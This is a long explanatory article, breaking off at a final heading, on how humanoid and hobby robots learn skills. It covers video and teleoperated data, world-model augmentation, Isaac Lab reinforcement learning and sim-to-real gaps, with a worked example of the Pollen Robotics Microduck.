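Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, argues against training humanoids on video in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people depend on them even for simple tasks. Brooks points to an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. Video records none of this touch information. He also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because researchers had already found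 good ways to capture and prepare sound and pictures for it. In his view, no comparable methods exist for touch, and collecting more video won't provide the missing data.

The bracket job shows why this objection is serious. A worker pinching a steel bracket with 2 newtons of force looks almost exactly like one pinching it with 20. A robot hand that copies only the visible finger positions will close until it touches the metal and then barely squeeze.

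*EgoScale* is a partial answer. Its policies received camera images, joint angles and a written instruction, but no touch signals, and they still learned to separate cards and use a syringe. This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that robots can't learn dexterous work this way at all. But the policies learned each task from teleoperated demonstrations as well as video, and the commands recorded in those demonstrations contain some information about grip. With only one robot demonstration per bottle, failures included an unstable grip after the cap came off, which is the kind of failure Brooks would expect.

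Other researchers have started recording touch along with video. *Ego2Real* (2026) trains two-handed skills from first-person demonstrations that include touch, and it cites two more papers from the same year with related aims. One uses touch data to transfer skills from people to robots, and the other uses the forces and torques at the points of contact as a guide. These researchers agree with Brooks that pictures leave out something important, but they don't share his pessimism about collecting it. Their data is more expensive to collect than video alone because people have to wear touch sensors, and the readings from a glove still have to match those from a robot's fingertips.

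For loose, rigid brackets, cameras and some practice on the robot are probably enough. If the brackets hook into one another, or the robot has to press them into a tight slot, the forces matter more and Brooks's objection is stronger.

### How much can one team record?

Suppose four people at the laboratory each work 40 hours a week for four weeks. They can either teleoperate two robots, each with an operator and a helper who refills the bin and deals with faults, or all wear cameras and sort brackets by hand. The recording shares and bracket times below are assumptions, which a laboratory can replace with its own figures.

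| | Teleoperation | Recording people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stations | 2 robots | 4 benches |
| Working hours at all stations | 320 | 640 |
| Share of time recorded | 50% | 80% |
| Hours of data | 160 | 512 |
| Time per bracket | 15 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Brackets moved | 38,400 | 614,400 |

Recording people produces about three times as many hours and 16 times as many brackets, without the need to buy a robot. The bigger advantage is that people outside the team can wear the cameras. Human Archive collects more than 2,000 hours a week, according to its *500hr-samples*. The two robots in the example record 40 hours a week, so they would need almost a year to record that much.

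O'Shei estimates that using teleoperation to collect as much data as the public part of Human 1M contains would take decades. It would take this laboratory 48 years. A company with 100 robots, each recording 20 hours a week, could do it in about a year, although 100 H2 Plus humanoids would cost $9.5 million even at the lowest listed price.

However, an hour of human video is less useful for the bracket job than an hour of robot data, and data from 614,400 brackets at the same four benches would be very repetitive. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra demonstrations soon stopped helping, while new objects and surroundings continued to help. Their own dataset covers 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects. They trained on it with 256 Nvidia data-centre processors, which few university laboratories could do.

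So the laboratory would do better to download a model that has already learned from human video and spend its time recording demonstrations on the robot. At 15 seconds per bracket, recording 100 teleoperated demonstrations takes 25 minutes, or less than an hour with interruptions. Even if half the recordings are unusable, the team can finish in an afternoon.

### Turning one recording into many

Those 100 demonstrations will all show the same bench, probably in the same light. A version of Cosmos called Cosmos Transfer can change the appearance of a recorded scene while keeping its movements. Rojas reports that Sereact, a German robotics software company, uses it in training its system for handling goods.

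For the bracket job, software would first extract the outlines and distances of the objects in each frame. A developer then describes a new appearance in words, such as rusty brackets in a green bin under evening light. Cosmos generates a video that keeps the original outlines and distances but changes the colours, surfaces and lighting to match the description. Because the arm follows the same path, the computer can attach the original joint commands to the new frames. Finally, a person or another model has to remove failed videos, such as those in which a bracket vanishes or merges with the tray.

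Twenty descriptions would turn 100 demonstrations into 2,000. The policy should then depend less on the colour of the bin, but it would still have only 100 different movements to learn from. Adding a generated film of oil to the metal also does not make the recorded grip any firmer.

A world model can also generate new movements. In Nvidia's DreamGen method, a developer gives the model a picture of the robot and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot doing the task. A second model then estimates the missing commands from the movements in the video. Nvidia reports that this method allowed it to develop GR00T 1.5 in 36 hours instead of spending months on manual data collection. But the commands are only estimates, and the video involves no physical contact, so a grip that looks perfect in it can still fail on a real bracket.

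Nvidia estimates large savings from synthetic data. It made 750,000 synthetic movement recordings for the first GR00T model in 11 hours and equated them with 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, or about 31 seconds each. This compares only length and doesn't establish that an hour of synthetic data is as useful for training as an hour of human demonstrations. NVIDIA (2026) also reports that Cosmos Data Factory, a set of ready-made data workflows, reduced the cost of generating scenes 45-fold. But that figure is for driving scenes, where the vehicle should avoid touching anything, whereas a humanoid robot often has to handle objects.

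In a March post, Nvidia argued that real-world data doesn't scale, and Rev Lebaredian, a vice-president, summed up the company's position as "compute is data". But Nvidia has also collected a million hours of data from real people at work, so it evidently doesn't regard generated video as a full replacement.

### What ChatGPT Astra does in the Cosmos workflow

A general world model's training data may not include the Agile ONE SN, so the model could generate the robot's hands with the wrong number of joints. Post-training on videos of the actual robot and bench should correct this. The third DGX Station workflow from Berlin covers this kind of post-training, but neither 凤凰网 nor 杨 explains which steps ChatGPT Astra carries out.

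Cosmos Data Factory offers the best clue to Astra's role in the Berlin workflow. A developer using Cosmos Data Factory types one request to a coding agent, which downloads the software, checks the computer and sets everything up. A second request starts the chosen workflow, and the agent coordinates the steps that select, alter and label the videos. Astra probably does a similar job in Berlin, perhaps preparing the video descriptions, starting the training runs and checking the results. Cosmos would still generate the video, and a separate policy would still control the robot.

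If so, Astra mainly saves engineering time. It can't supply the grip forces missing from the original recordings, and a mistake in its descriptions could spread through thousands of generated videos before anyone noticed. The workflow is open source, but Astra is a commercial OpenAI product, so a laboratory that films inside a customer's factory should check whether any footage would be sent off-site.

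## Training skills in simulation

Human demonstrations rarely show a policy what to do when a bracket slips or two come out of the bin together. A policy can learn to handle such cases by practising in Isaac Lab 3.0, Nvidia's simulation framework. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on the framework, it combines physics simulation on graphics processors, realistic camera images, models of motors and sensors, and tools for varying the physics between attempts.

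### One training run

The developer first loads a robot, a bin, a tray and some brackets into a scene, and decides how each attempt starts and ends. In this example, each attempt involves one bracket and lasts at most ten seconds. The robot uses one seven-joint arm and a 22-joint hand, like those of the H2 Plus design.

The developer then chooses the observations. Joint angles and speeds are easy to include because a real robot measures them too. The bracket's position is harder, because the simulator provides it exactly but a real robot has to work it out from camera images. One solution is to train a first policy with the exact positions, then train a second policy, which receives only images, to copy the first one's actions. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) includes a step of this kind, called vision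 distillation, in training a robot to pick up objects.

Each action is 29 numbers, one for each joint, sent 50 times a second. In NVIDIA's exercise *Training a Gear Insertion Policy and ROS Deployment*, an arm learns to put gears on pegs. Each number in the arm's actions is a small change to a joint angle, so a single bad output moves the arm only slightly.

The developer also defines the reward, and training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

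J(π) = E[r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …] = E[Σ γ^t · r(t)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the average over many attempts, which differ because the brackets start in different places and the policy's movements include some randomness. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At 50 steps a second, a reward five seconds away keeps only 8% of its value with γ = 0.99, because 0.99^250 is about 0.08, but 61% with γ = 0.998. With the lower value, a policy that needs five seconds to reach the tray would gain little from getting there.

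A reward can easily produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the developer gives 0.1 points for every step with a bracket in the air and 10 points for putting it in the tray, which ends the attempt. A policy that lifts the bracket after two seconds and puts it in the tray three seconds later gets 15 + 10 = 25 points before discounting, while one that lifts it and holds it until time runs out gets 40. Training would therefore teach the robot to keep holding the bracket instead of putting it in the tray. The developer could prevent this by rewarding the lift only once. According to NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab 3.0 Beta 2*, the notes for a preliminary version from June, the framework also logs success rates in its reinforcement-learning tasks, so a developer could spot the mistake if the reward rose while the success rate stayed at zero.

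The simulator runs thousands of copies of the scene at once, each with its own robot and brackets. 박's *SimReady 에셋으로 Isaac Sim에서 UR17G 팔이 캔을 옮기는 픽 앤 플레이스 만들기* (2026), a Korean forum post about robot simulation, links to an account of a school competition in which teams used 4,096 copies to teach Unitree robots to walk. The organisers deliberately included one bad value in the starting reward settings, and the students had to find it from their training results.

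If the bracket policy needs 100 million steps, at 50 steps a second, it needs about 556 hours of robot experience. A single real robot would have to work for 23 days without a break. If 4,096 simulated copies share the work, each runs for about eight minutes, enough for 49 full-length attempts.

Those eight minutes are simulated time, and the computer can take much longer to run them. *RoboDojo brings bimanual tasks to Isaac Lab* (O'Shei, 2026) puts the speed of parallel simulation at millions of steps per hour. At ten million steps an hour, the run would take ten hours. With a simple scene that reached 50,000 steps a second, it would take only 33 minutes.

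### How PPO improves the policy

The usual update method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Developers using Isaac Lab don't have to write it themselves, since NVIDIA's *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0* lists five supported reinforcement-learning libraries.

During training, the policy adds a little randomness to each movement, so one copy closes its fingers slightly early and another slightly late. If every copy takes 24 steps (about half a second) between updates, the batch contains 98,304 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward normally follows each situation. If the critic estimates 6 points and closing early leads to 9, that action has an advantage of 3. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

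The danger is that one lucky batch changes the policy so much that it forgets how to reach into the bin. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one, using the ratio ρ = π_new(a|o) / π_old(a|o), and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" means that values outside the range count as 0.8 or 1.2. If closing early worked well, making it 20% more likely improves this score, but going further adds nothing. The copies then collect a new batch with the updated policy. At 98,304 steps per batch, 100 million steps allow about 1,000 such updates.

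### Varying the physics and exporting the result

So far every copy has the same physics, and the policy could learn a grip that works only with that amount of friction. A 200 g bracket weighs about 2 newtons. Two fingertips can hold it only if each presses with at least 0.98/μ newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. This is 2 newtons for dry metal with μ = 0.5 and 6.5 newtons for oily metal with μ = 0.15. A policy trained only on dry brackets that learned to press with 3 newtons would drop the oily ones.

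Developers therefore give each copy different physics, a method called domain randomisation. One copy has slippery brackets, another has heavier ones, and a third has weak motors. The policy now earns the highest average reward by gripping firmly enough for nearly all of them. However, a policy trained for every possible bracket may squeeze harder than it needs to, which is harmless with steel but can damage a strawberry. Too wide a range of physics can also stop the policy from learning anything.

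Finally, the developer exports the policy network to a file that other software can run. NVIDIA's gear policy, for example, runs on real arms without Isaac Lab. The network's inputs must be in the same order and units as in training, and the same instructions list consistent inputs among the basic requirements for transfer. If the robot's software sends the wrist angle in place of the elbow angle, even a well-trained policy will move the arm incorrectly and may hit the bin.

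### What a physics engine computes

A physics engine moves the scene forward in small steps, perhaps 200 a second, or four for each decision by the policy. In each step it adds up the forces on every object, finds which shapes are touching, calculates the contact forces that keep them from passing through one another, and updates all speeds and positions. The calculation is simple for a bracket in free fall, whose speed changes by force ÷ mass × time step.

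Contact is harder because the forces go from zero to large almost instantly. A fingertip closing at 0.2 metres per second moves 1 mm in one 5-millisecond step, so it may be halfway through a 2 mm steel sheet before the engine detects the collision. If the engine then pushes the two apart too hard, the bracket shoots across the bench, and if it pushes too gently, the finger sinks into the metal and holds it in a way no real finger could. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Isaac Sim 5.1 describe a change in the order of the contact calculations to reduce this problem with grippers.

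A heap of brackets is harder to simulate than a single bracket. Each bracket rests on several others, so every contact force depends on the rest, and each contact can either stick or slide. Physics engines typically calculate these forces by repeated approximation and stop after a limited number of rounds. The remaining error can make a simulated heap creep or tremble when a real one would lie still.

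### PhysX or Newton?

PhysX is the older of Isaac Lab 3.0's two physics engines, and NVIDIA's *Physics Backends* describes it as production-ready, with broad coverage of Isaac Lab's features. The other engine, Newton, is differentiable, which means it can calculate how a small change in, say, friction would affect a result. PPO doesn't need these calculations, but they can help a developer adjust a simulation to match measurements from a real robot.

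Newton also has several solvers, which calculate motion and contact. NVIDIA's *Newton Backend* lists a main solver based on MuJoCo, a well-known physics engine for robotics, and an experimental one for cloth and soft bodies. A third, Kamino, was still in beta. Disney built it and uses it to train its robot version of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, according to The Robot Report's *NVIDIA works with global robotics leaders to make physical AI a reality* (2026).

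Nvidia's speed comparisons favour Newton. Docca reports up to 2.5 times the training throughput on a benchmark for dexterous hands with camera input, but this compares Isaac Lab 3.0 running Newton with version 2.3 running PhysX, so some of the gain may come from changes to Isaac Lab. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* gives Newton's beta version a smaller advantage, up to 65% over PhysX when a hand manipulates an object.

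A developer can choose the engine with one setting in the training command, but Nvidia's *Solver Comparison* warns that contact and friction differ enough between engines that most tasks need retuning. Developers can also use this difference to check a policy. If a bracket policy trained in PhysX fails in Newton after a fair attempt at retuning the scene, it has probably learned to exploit a quirk of PhysX and may well fail on the robot too. Nvidia has moved policies between the engines in both directions, and has run a walking policy trained in Newton on a real G1.

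Loose steel brackets don't bend noticeably, so PhysX is the safer starting point for the laboratory. A project with cables or cloth has more reason to use Newton, even though it is less polished. Newton has also changed quickly, from version 1.0 in March 2026 to the version 1.6.1 that NVIDIA's *Release notes* list for Isaac Sim 6.2, so researchers should publish the version number with their results.

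### What makes an object "SimReady"

A manufacturer's 3D model of a gripper usually contains its shape and little else. If a developer drops it into a simulator, the engine doesn't know how heavy the fingers are, how far they open or how strongly they close. NVIDIA's *What Is SimReady?* sets out what a simulation-ready asset adds:

- mass, centre of mass and inertia (the resistance to turning)
- surface friction and elasticity
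- a collision shape, which the engine uses to detect contact
- joints and their limits, for objects with moving parts
- labels that identify the object and its material, and properties that affect sensors such as lidar

The collision shape is worth checking because it's often simpler than the visible one. If the bracket is L-shaped and its collision shape is the smallest convex solid around it, an invisible block fills the inside of the L. The simulated brackets then can't hook into one another, so the policy never trains on separating them.

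According to 박, some manufacturers, including Universal Robots and Robotiq, maintain their own entries in SimReady Central, the Berlin library of more than 2,000 assets. Nvidia's overview, which still gives an earlier count of 1,000, mentions props, industrial robots and warehouse environments. The laboratory can reasonably hope to find a bin and a robot arm there, but not its own bracket. It would have to convert the bracket's design file with Nvidia's tools and then check the physical values. A kitchen scale is enough to measure the mass. To measure friction, someone can put the bracket on a metal plate and tilt the plate until the bracket slides. If it slides at 17 degrees, the coefficient of friction, μ, is tan 17°, or about 0.3.

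Nvidia's validation software checks that an asset's settings suit its intended use, but a gripper that passes may still be unable to hold an object. *Build a Robot Pick-and-Place Simulation with SimReady Assets* (Bailey, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that moves a drinks can with a two-finger Robotiq gripper. An AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol assembled the scene and wrote the control code. 박 opened the files and found that the gripper had passed the PhysX joint check, but that the validation had skipped a test of whether it could close on an object and lift it.

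The can reached its target in the simulation, but it always started in the same place, and the robot used no camera. According to the tutorial, the result doesn't establish reliability on real hardware or with other objects. So SimReady saves the laboratory some data entry, but it still has to test the grip.

### The workflow for dexterous hands

The second DGX Station workflow from Berlin trains skills for dexterous hands in simulation. The gripper in the can example mainly opens and closes. A five-fingered hand can also turn a bracket between its fingers, but it must repeatedly release one contact and make another without dropping the part. Random movements of 20 finger joints almost never produce such a sequence, so training needs far more attempts.

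The launch reports name neither the hand nor the tasks in the workflow. NVIDIA's *Streamline Robot Learning with Whole Body Control and Enhanced Teleoperation* gives an example of this kind of training from the previous version of the framework. A Kuka arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand learns to turn objects to a required orientation. The example command starts four processes and sets the number of copies to 40,960, ten times as many as in the bracket example.

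Isaac Lab 2.3 also added two methods that help with such tasks. Automatic domain randomisation starts with a narrow range of physics and widens it as the policy improves, so the hand first learns to turn an easy object and later trains on slippery or heavy ones. Population-based training runs several policies with different settings, such as learning rates or reward weights, and periodically replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. Both methods automate adjustments that a researcher would otherwise make manually over many failed runs.

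The DGX Station workflow may well use the same methods. Before relying on it, the laboratory should check how many copies of its own scene fit on one DGX Station, since camera images take up much more memory than joint angles.

### Why a trained policy fails on the real robot

The sim-to-real gap has several causes, and a developer can often recognise them from the robot's behaviour.

| Cause | What happens at the bench | Common remedy |
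| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong friction or mass | Brackets slip out of a grip that held in simulation | Measure the parts, and vary both values in training |
| Simplified motors and joints | The arm lags, overshoots or stops short | Fit the motor model to recordings from the real arm |
| Delay | Fingers close late, or the hand swings around its target | Measure the delay and include it in training |
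| Backlash (play in the gears) | Fingertips miss by millimetres after a joint reverses | Correct the position by camera or touch, or use softer fingers |
| Different camera images | The hand reaches beside the bracket | Calibrate the cameras, and vary the lighting and camera position |
| Errors in simulated contact | The robot attempts a grip that only works in the simulator | Test in a second engine, then practise on the robot |

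If 60 milliseconds pass between a camera image and the resulting movement, the policy is acting on information three steps old. A hand moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 18 mm in that time, which is enough to miss a small bracket. In a simulator that delivers every image instantly, the policy never learns to allow for the delay. O'Shei names delay and backlash as reasons why a policy that succeeds in simulation can drop parts or jam on real hardware. Backlash, or play, of 0.2 degrees at the shoulder of the H2 Plus would move the wrist by about 2.4 mm with the arm extended.

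Better models can remove part of the error. NVIDIA's notes for Isaac Sim 5.0 describe two improvements to PhysX. One is a joint friction model resembling the Stribeck curve, in which resistance is high as a joint starts to move and then falls. The other reduces a motor's available torque at high speed, as in a real electric motor. Without these effects, a simulated arm may make small corrections that friction would prevent in the real arm, or accelerate faster than the real motors can.

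Measurement and randomisation work best together. If the laboratory knows only that the friction coefficient is between 0.1 and 0.8, the policy has to learn grip forces from 1.2 to 9.8 newtons. Ten minutes with the tilting plate might narrow the range to 0.25–0.35, and training can then focus on a grip of 3 to 4 newtons. A wide range is better for causes that nobody can measure well, such as exactly how two burred edges catch.

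### Gears, cables and the last centimetre

Nvidia's best-documented assembly example is a gear task it developed with Universal Robots. Nvidia's *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Industrial Robotic Assembly Applications* describes a policy trained in Isaac Lab that works on a real UR10e arm without further training on the robot. The policy handles three sizes of gear. The current instructions also cover a second arm, the Flexiv Rizon 4s.

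This is stronger evidence than a simulated success, because putting a gear on a peg involves the close contact that simulators handle badly. But it doesn't show how often the policy works. NVIDIA's *Tutorial for Gear Assembly with Contact Rich Insertion Policy and cuMotion* warns that the model is experimental and "may or may not perform as expected", so a factory couldn't plan a production line around it.

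The tutorial also combines the learned policy with cuMotion, Nvidia's software for planning arm movements. The planner can move the gear to the peg, leaving only the insertion to the policy. Ordinary planners are good at moving a hand through empty space, so the laboratory could divide the bracket job in the same way and train the policy only on the few centimetres where the fingers touch the metal.

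Assembly was one of Nvidia's main subjects at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, with gears, cables and small components as examples. Docca describes how a company called MicroAGI uses a YAM robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. AI agents build and calibrate the simulated scene, and GR00T 2 then trains in it by reinforcement learning, using Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton. Swapping cables is a harder test than handling a rigid gear because a cable bends differently each time the arm picks it up, and the plug has to enter the socket at the right angle. But Docca gives no number of attempts or success rate for the task. The Robot Report's March article gives neither figure for Samsung's cable-handling robots, for which a company called Lightwheel is helping to calibrate Newton.

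Hughes reports success rates, though for picking up objects rather than assembling them. The study examines the small errors in position or contact that remain after careful training, which it calls the "last centimeter gap". The policy learned in simulation with a rigid gripper. The real robot used either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which could give way slightly on contact.

With the table 6 mm higher than expected, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and the compliant one in 63.3%. Safety stops ended 53.3% of attempts with the rigid gripper and 16.7% with the compliant one. A rigid finger that meets the table early pushes against it until the robot shuts down, while a compliant finger bends and can still close around the object.

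These percentages are consistent with 11 successful lifts in 30 attempts with one gripper and 19 in 30 with the other. With so few attempts, the difference could be partly luck. The drop in safety stops, from 16 to 5, is more convincing. Even with the better gripper, more than a third of the attempts failed because of a height error of about a pencil's thickness, so a laboratory should measure the height of its bench before blaming the policy.

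Compliance also requires no new training. The laboratory could try soft covers on its humanoid's fingertips, but it would have to check that they don't dull the touch sensors.

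## The $399 Microduck as a small worked example

Unlike the invented bracket job, the Microduck is a real example. It is a two-legged robot shaped like a duck, and its makers have published the software that trains it. Outside developers have repeated part of the training on their own or rented computers, so a reader can follow a policy from an untrained network to a walk and see where the robot still falls over.

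### What the robot is and who makes it

Pollen Robotics, a Bordeaux company that Hugging Face bought in 2025, makes the Microduck. The company's *Meet Microduck* describes a robot 25 cm tall and under 800 g, with 15 motors, a camera, a small depth sensor, two motion sensors and a beak that can grip. It can walk, sit, get up after many kinds of fall and, with wheels on its feet, roller-skate. It makes noises but doesn't talk.

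The depth sensor is a very simple lidar. According to Popa (2026), in *Hugging Face's Microduck is a $399 robot that roller skates*, it measures distance at 64 points in an 8 × 8 grid, and the battery lasts about an hour. The beak can lift about 100 g, so the robot could pick up a sock but not one of the 200 g brackets. (The product page lists "800 g" above the words "to pick up", but that must be the weight of the robot itself.)

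Pollen made the robot small because robots fall a lot while they learn. By the estimate used for the humanoids, a falling Microduck releases about 1 joule, compared with 275 for the Agile ONE SN. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fried (2026) that the robot is "made to move, ready to fall" (*Hugging Face debuts "Microduck," a $399 robot*). But Pollen also sells a $119 developer pack with three spare motors, so it evidently expects some motors to wear out or break.

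Many people first saw the Microduck beside Jensen Huang in Berlin and took it for an Nvidia product. *Knuddel-Alarm 🦆 Nvidias Roboter-Enten rocken die Herzen ❤️* (Schock, 2026) calls the robots Nvidia's in its headline, although the article names the real makers. Pollen had been taking orders since 27 August, eight weeks before the keynote. The robot's onboard processor comes from Rockchip, a Chinese chipmaker. Nvidia is connected to the robot through its reported purchase of Hugging Face, and the outside developer who said which graphics card they trained on used an Nvidia card.

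Pollen Robotics' product page, *Microduck*, lists MuJoCo as the simulator for every policy, although a Hindi news report by Jagran (2026) includes Isaac Sim among its keywords. Developers run MuJoCo through mjlab, a small training framework that defines tasks much as Isaac Lab does. The physics is also close to Nvidia's, since Newton's main solver builds on MuJoCo. The steps below would therefore look familiar to an Isaac Lab user, but because the Microduck doesn't use Isaac, its results are not evidence of how well Isaac Lab works.

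The product page also calls the robot open source, which is only partly true. The control software, simulation, training code and trained policies are open under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the hardware is not, as Popa points out. An owner can retrain how the robot walks and sell the result, but can't download plans to build another robot.

### Learning to walk

Training starts with a simulated duck, which needs the same joints, masses and motor limits as the real one. Fifty times a second, the walking policy receives 61 numbers and returns 14. The duck has 15 motors, and the one without an output probably opens the beak, which isn't needed for walking.

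Neither the developers' model pages nor the product page lists the 61 inputs. Walking policies usually receive each joint's angle and speed and the policy's previous output, which would account for 42 of the inputs here. Others would describe how the body is tilting and turning. The rest include the command, which specifies how fast to move forward, move sideways and turn. The simulator changes the command during training so that the policy learns to walk at many speeds.

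Sixty-one numbers are too few to hold a camera image or even the depth sensor's 64 readings, so the duck can sense that it is tipping as it walks but can't detect a step ahead.

The reward has to describe a good walk in numbers. A simplified version with four terms is

r = 2·exp(−(v − v*)²/0.1) + cos θ − 0.1·s − 0.2·P

where v is the robot's forward speed, v* is the speed the command asks for, θ is the tilt of the body, s is the sum of the squared changes in the 14 outputs since the previous step, and P is the motor power in watts. The first term rewards the right speed and the second rewards staying upright. The last two penalise jerky movement and wasted energy. These weights are illustrative and are not Pollen's, but they are enough to compare three ways of responding to a command of 0.5 metres per second.

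| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Tilt | s | Power | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing still | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0.3 W | 1.10 |
| Jerky run | 0.50 | 20° | 4 | 2 W | 2.14 |
| Smooth walk | 0.45 | 5° | 0.5 | 1 W | 2.70 |

The smooth walk scores highest, even though it is slightly too slow. But if the developer had given the speed term a weight of 0.2 instead of 2, standing still would earn 0.96 and the smooth walk 0.94, so training would produce a duck that stands still. Finding weights that avoid this is a large part of the work and often takes several runs.

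A fall normally ends the attempt, so a duck that falls after two seconds loses the reward it could have earned afterwards. Early in training nearly every copy falls immediately, and PPO makes the movements of those that stay up a little longer more likely. The policy learns to step later, once it can balance well enough to earn reward from the speed term.

Duck Together's *MicroDuck RL* documents one such run from outside the company. The run used 4,096 simulated ducks and 6,000 PPO updates, and took 1 hour and 59 minutes on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top graphics card for home computers. If each duck took 24 steps between updates, as in the bracket example, the run contained about 590 million steps. A single real duck would need to walk non-stop for 137 days, with a new battery every hour, to collect that much experience.

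At the end of the run, the average attempt lasted about 920 steps, or 18 seconds. If the limit was 20 seconds, a common setting, most of the ducks were still standing when time ran out. The policy could stand and walk steadily, but it followed the requested speed less accurately than Pollen's own walk. A newcomer can therefore get a steady walk from two hours of training with published code, but matching Pollen's accuracy takes more tuning.

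The graphics card costs several times as much as the robot. Developers can start more cheaply by renting a computer by the hour. In *microduck walk*, neil-jo trained a policy with 4,000 updates on Hugging Face's rental service. Seeed Studio, an electronics supplier, has instructions for training on a Jetson, Nvidia's small computer for robots. It suggests halving the number of ducks from 4,096, repeatedly if necessary, to as few as 512. With fewer ducks, each update uses less experience, so the run will probably need more updates.

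### From the simulator to the robot

The developer next exports the policy to a single file. The policy's inputs have very different sizes, since a joint's speed might reach 10 while the body's tilt stays below 0.3. Training works better when a program first rescales them to a similar range. Pollen's export script stores this rescaling in the file with the network, so the robot can feed in its raw sensor readings.

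*Microduck flat-walking PPO*, another outsider's record of a training run, describes some checks made before release. The developer confirmed that the network's outputs were finite and changed when the inputs did, then recorded an eight-second simulation at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second. These checks can detect a damaged file or a duck that stands still, but not a walk that works in simulation and slips on a real floor.

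One typed command downloads the policy from Hugging Face and loads it into the robot's slot for walking. That policy then runs until something else replaces it, whereas a kick runs once and returns control to the walking policy.

According to Pollen's product page, the owner then refines the simulation, retrains the policy and loads it again. For example, if the real duck drags its left foot, the owner might find that the knee motor responds later than its simulated copy, add the delay to the simulation and retrain. The owner can do each round at a desk in an evening, whereas a humanoid would need a clear floor and probably a gantry.

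Pollen advertises "sim2real that works" and has published a video showing one behaviour side by side in the simulator and on the robot. The video is good evidence that the method can succeed, but it doesn't include a count of attempts or falls. Outside developers can't supply one until they have their own robots.

### Where the walk fails

Pollen's standard walk, alpha_walking, struggles on rough ground. *microduck rough walk e* compares it with a version trained for 800 more updates on simulated tiles, small stairs, rubble and slopes. In 110 trials on rough ground, the standard walk fell 32 times and the retrained one 14 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the retrained walk, the robot also crossed slopes of 6 to 9 degrees, which it could not do with the standard one, and used no more motor power.

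The Microduck still fell when it walked down steps of 2 cm or more. Two centimeters is 8% of the robot's height, equivalent to an 11 cm step for the Agile ONE SN. A robot that walks without vision detects a downward step only when its foot fails to meet the ground, and by then it is already tipping forward. On rubble about 2 cm high, the duck stepped in place.

The retrained walk also turned too slowly. When commanded to turn at 1 radian per second, a full circle in about 6 seconds, the duck turned at 0.41 radians per second and needed 15 seconds. The reward may explain this. Turning too slowly loses a little reward at each step, while falling loses all the reward the duck could still have earned, so on difficult ground turning slowly can earn more reward overall.

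A second attempt started from scratch instead of from the standard walk. RemiFabre reports in *microduck rough walk g* that it fell 12 times in the same 110 trials, too close to 14 to count as an improvement. In a side-by-side comparison, though, it was the only policy to stay upright on both a 2 cm staircase and a 9-degree slope. But it used 17% more motor power than the standard walk, which heats the motors, and turned even more slowly, at 0.29 radians per second.

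All of these numbers come from simulation, and neither rough-ground policy had run on a physical robot. RemiFabre is less sure that the version trained from scratch will transfer, because it doesn't build on a walk that already works on the real duck. An owner trying either one should start on carpet and check the motors' temperature.

Walking is also easier than the bracket job because a duck on a flat floor touches nothing else. A hand reaching into a bin touches several brackets that shift as it moves, and the policy needs cameras to find them. A student who has trained a Microduck will understand rewards, updates and the sim-to-real gap, but will have learned little about grasping. The beak offers some practice with light objects.

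### The demonstration in Berlin

Huang brought several Microducks on stage on 21 October and gave them spoken instructions. The best account is a Reuters report published by KSL, *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026). Huang asked the robots for somersaults and later told them to nap. Three "promptly keeled over", and the fourth needed more prompting. As he finished his speech, one duck was facing the wrong way, and he told it to pay attention.

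The three ducks that keeled over almost certainly did as Huang asked. Schock treats their fall as a mishap and cites the Reuters report for it, but that report contrasts the three with the fourth, which makes sense only if keeling over was the right response and the fourth duck hadn't obeyed. Two other accounts support this reading. *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (trend, 2026), which carries an Austrian news agency's report, lists napping, sitting down and turning cartwheels among the things the ducks do on request. Jagran describes them as sitting, standing and lying down on command. A robot with short legs and no arms has few graceful ways to lie down, so doing it on command could easily look like a malfunction.

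The somersaults may have gone worse. Schock repeats Business Insider's statement that only two ducks performed one and another lagged behind. This is second-hand, and Schock used AI tools to help write the article, so it deserves less weight than the Reuters account. The somersault is a prepared trick. Seeed Studio counts nine official policies in Pollen's training code, two more than the product page lists, and one is a forward roll.

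For a robot to act on a spoken command, a microphone has to pick up the words, and software has to turn them into text and match the text to an available action. The robot then runs the policy for that action. The Microduck has a microphone, but the news reports don't say whether the ducks did all of this themselves or had help from a nearby computer or a person. The audience would have seen much the same thing in each case.

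The demonstration is decent evidence for the last stage, because policies from a simulator ran on several physical robots on a stage floor. It is much weaker evidence that the ducks understood anything, since a list pairing the word "nap" with one policy and "somersault" with another would be enough to explain their behavior. A better test would use requests that nobody had prepared, such as "lie down behind the white one". To do that, the robot would have to work out what the words referred to, find the other duck and plan a route. Such a test would also be closer to Huang's comparison with ChatGPT.

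This is presumably the Berlin demonstration that Liang criticised. The criticisms of motion control and stability are fair if the somersaults went as Schock reports. The criticism of comprehension is harder to judge, because the fourth duck may not have picked up the order over the noise of the hall.

The duck faced the wrong way because its walking command contains a turning speed but no direction to face. If the robot drifts by 1 degree per second, it will be side-on to the audience after a minute and a half, and the walking policy will not correct this. Another program or a person has to detect the error and send a correction.

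One show also isn't enough to work out a success rate. Three successful naps out of four would be consistent with a true success rate of 20% and with one of 99%.

### Orders and delivery

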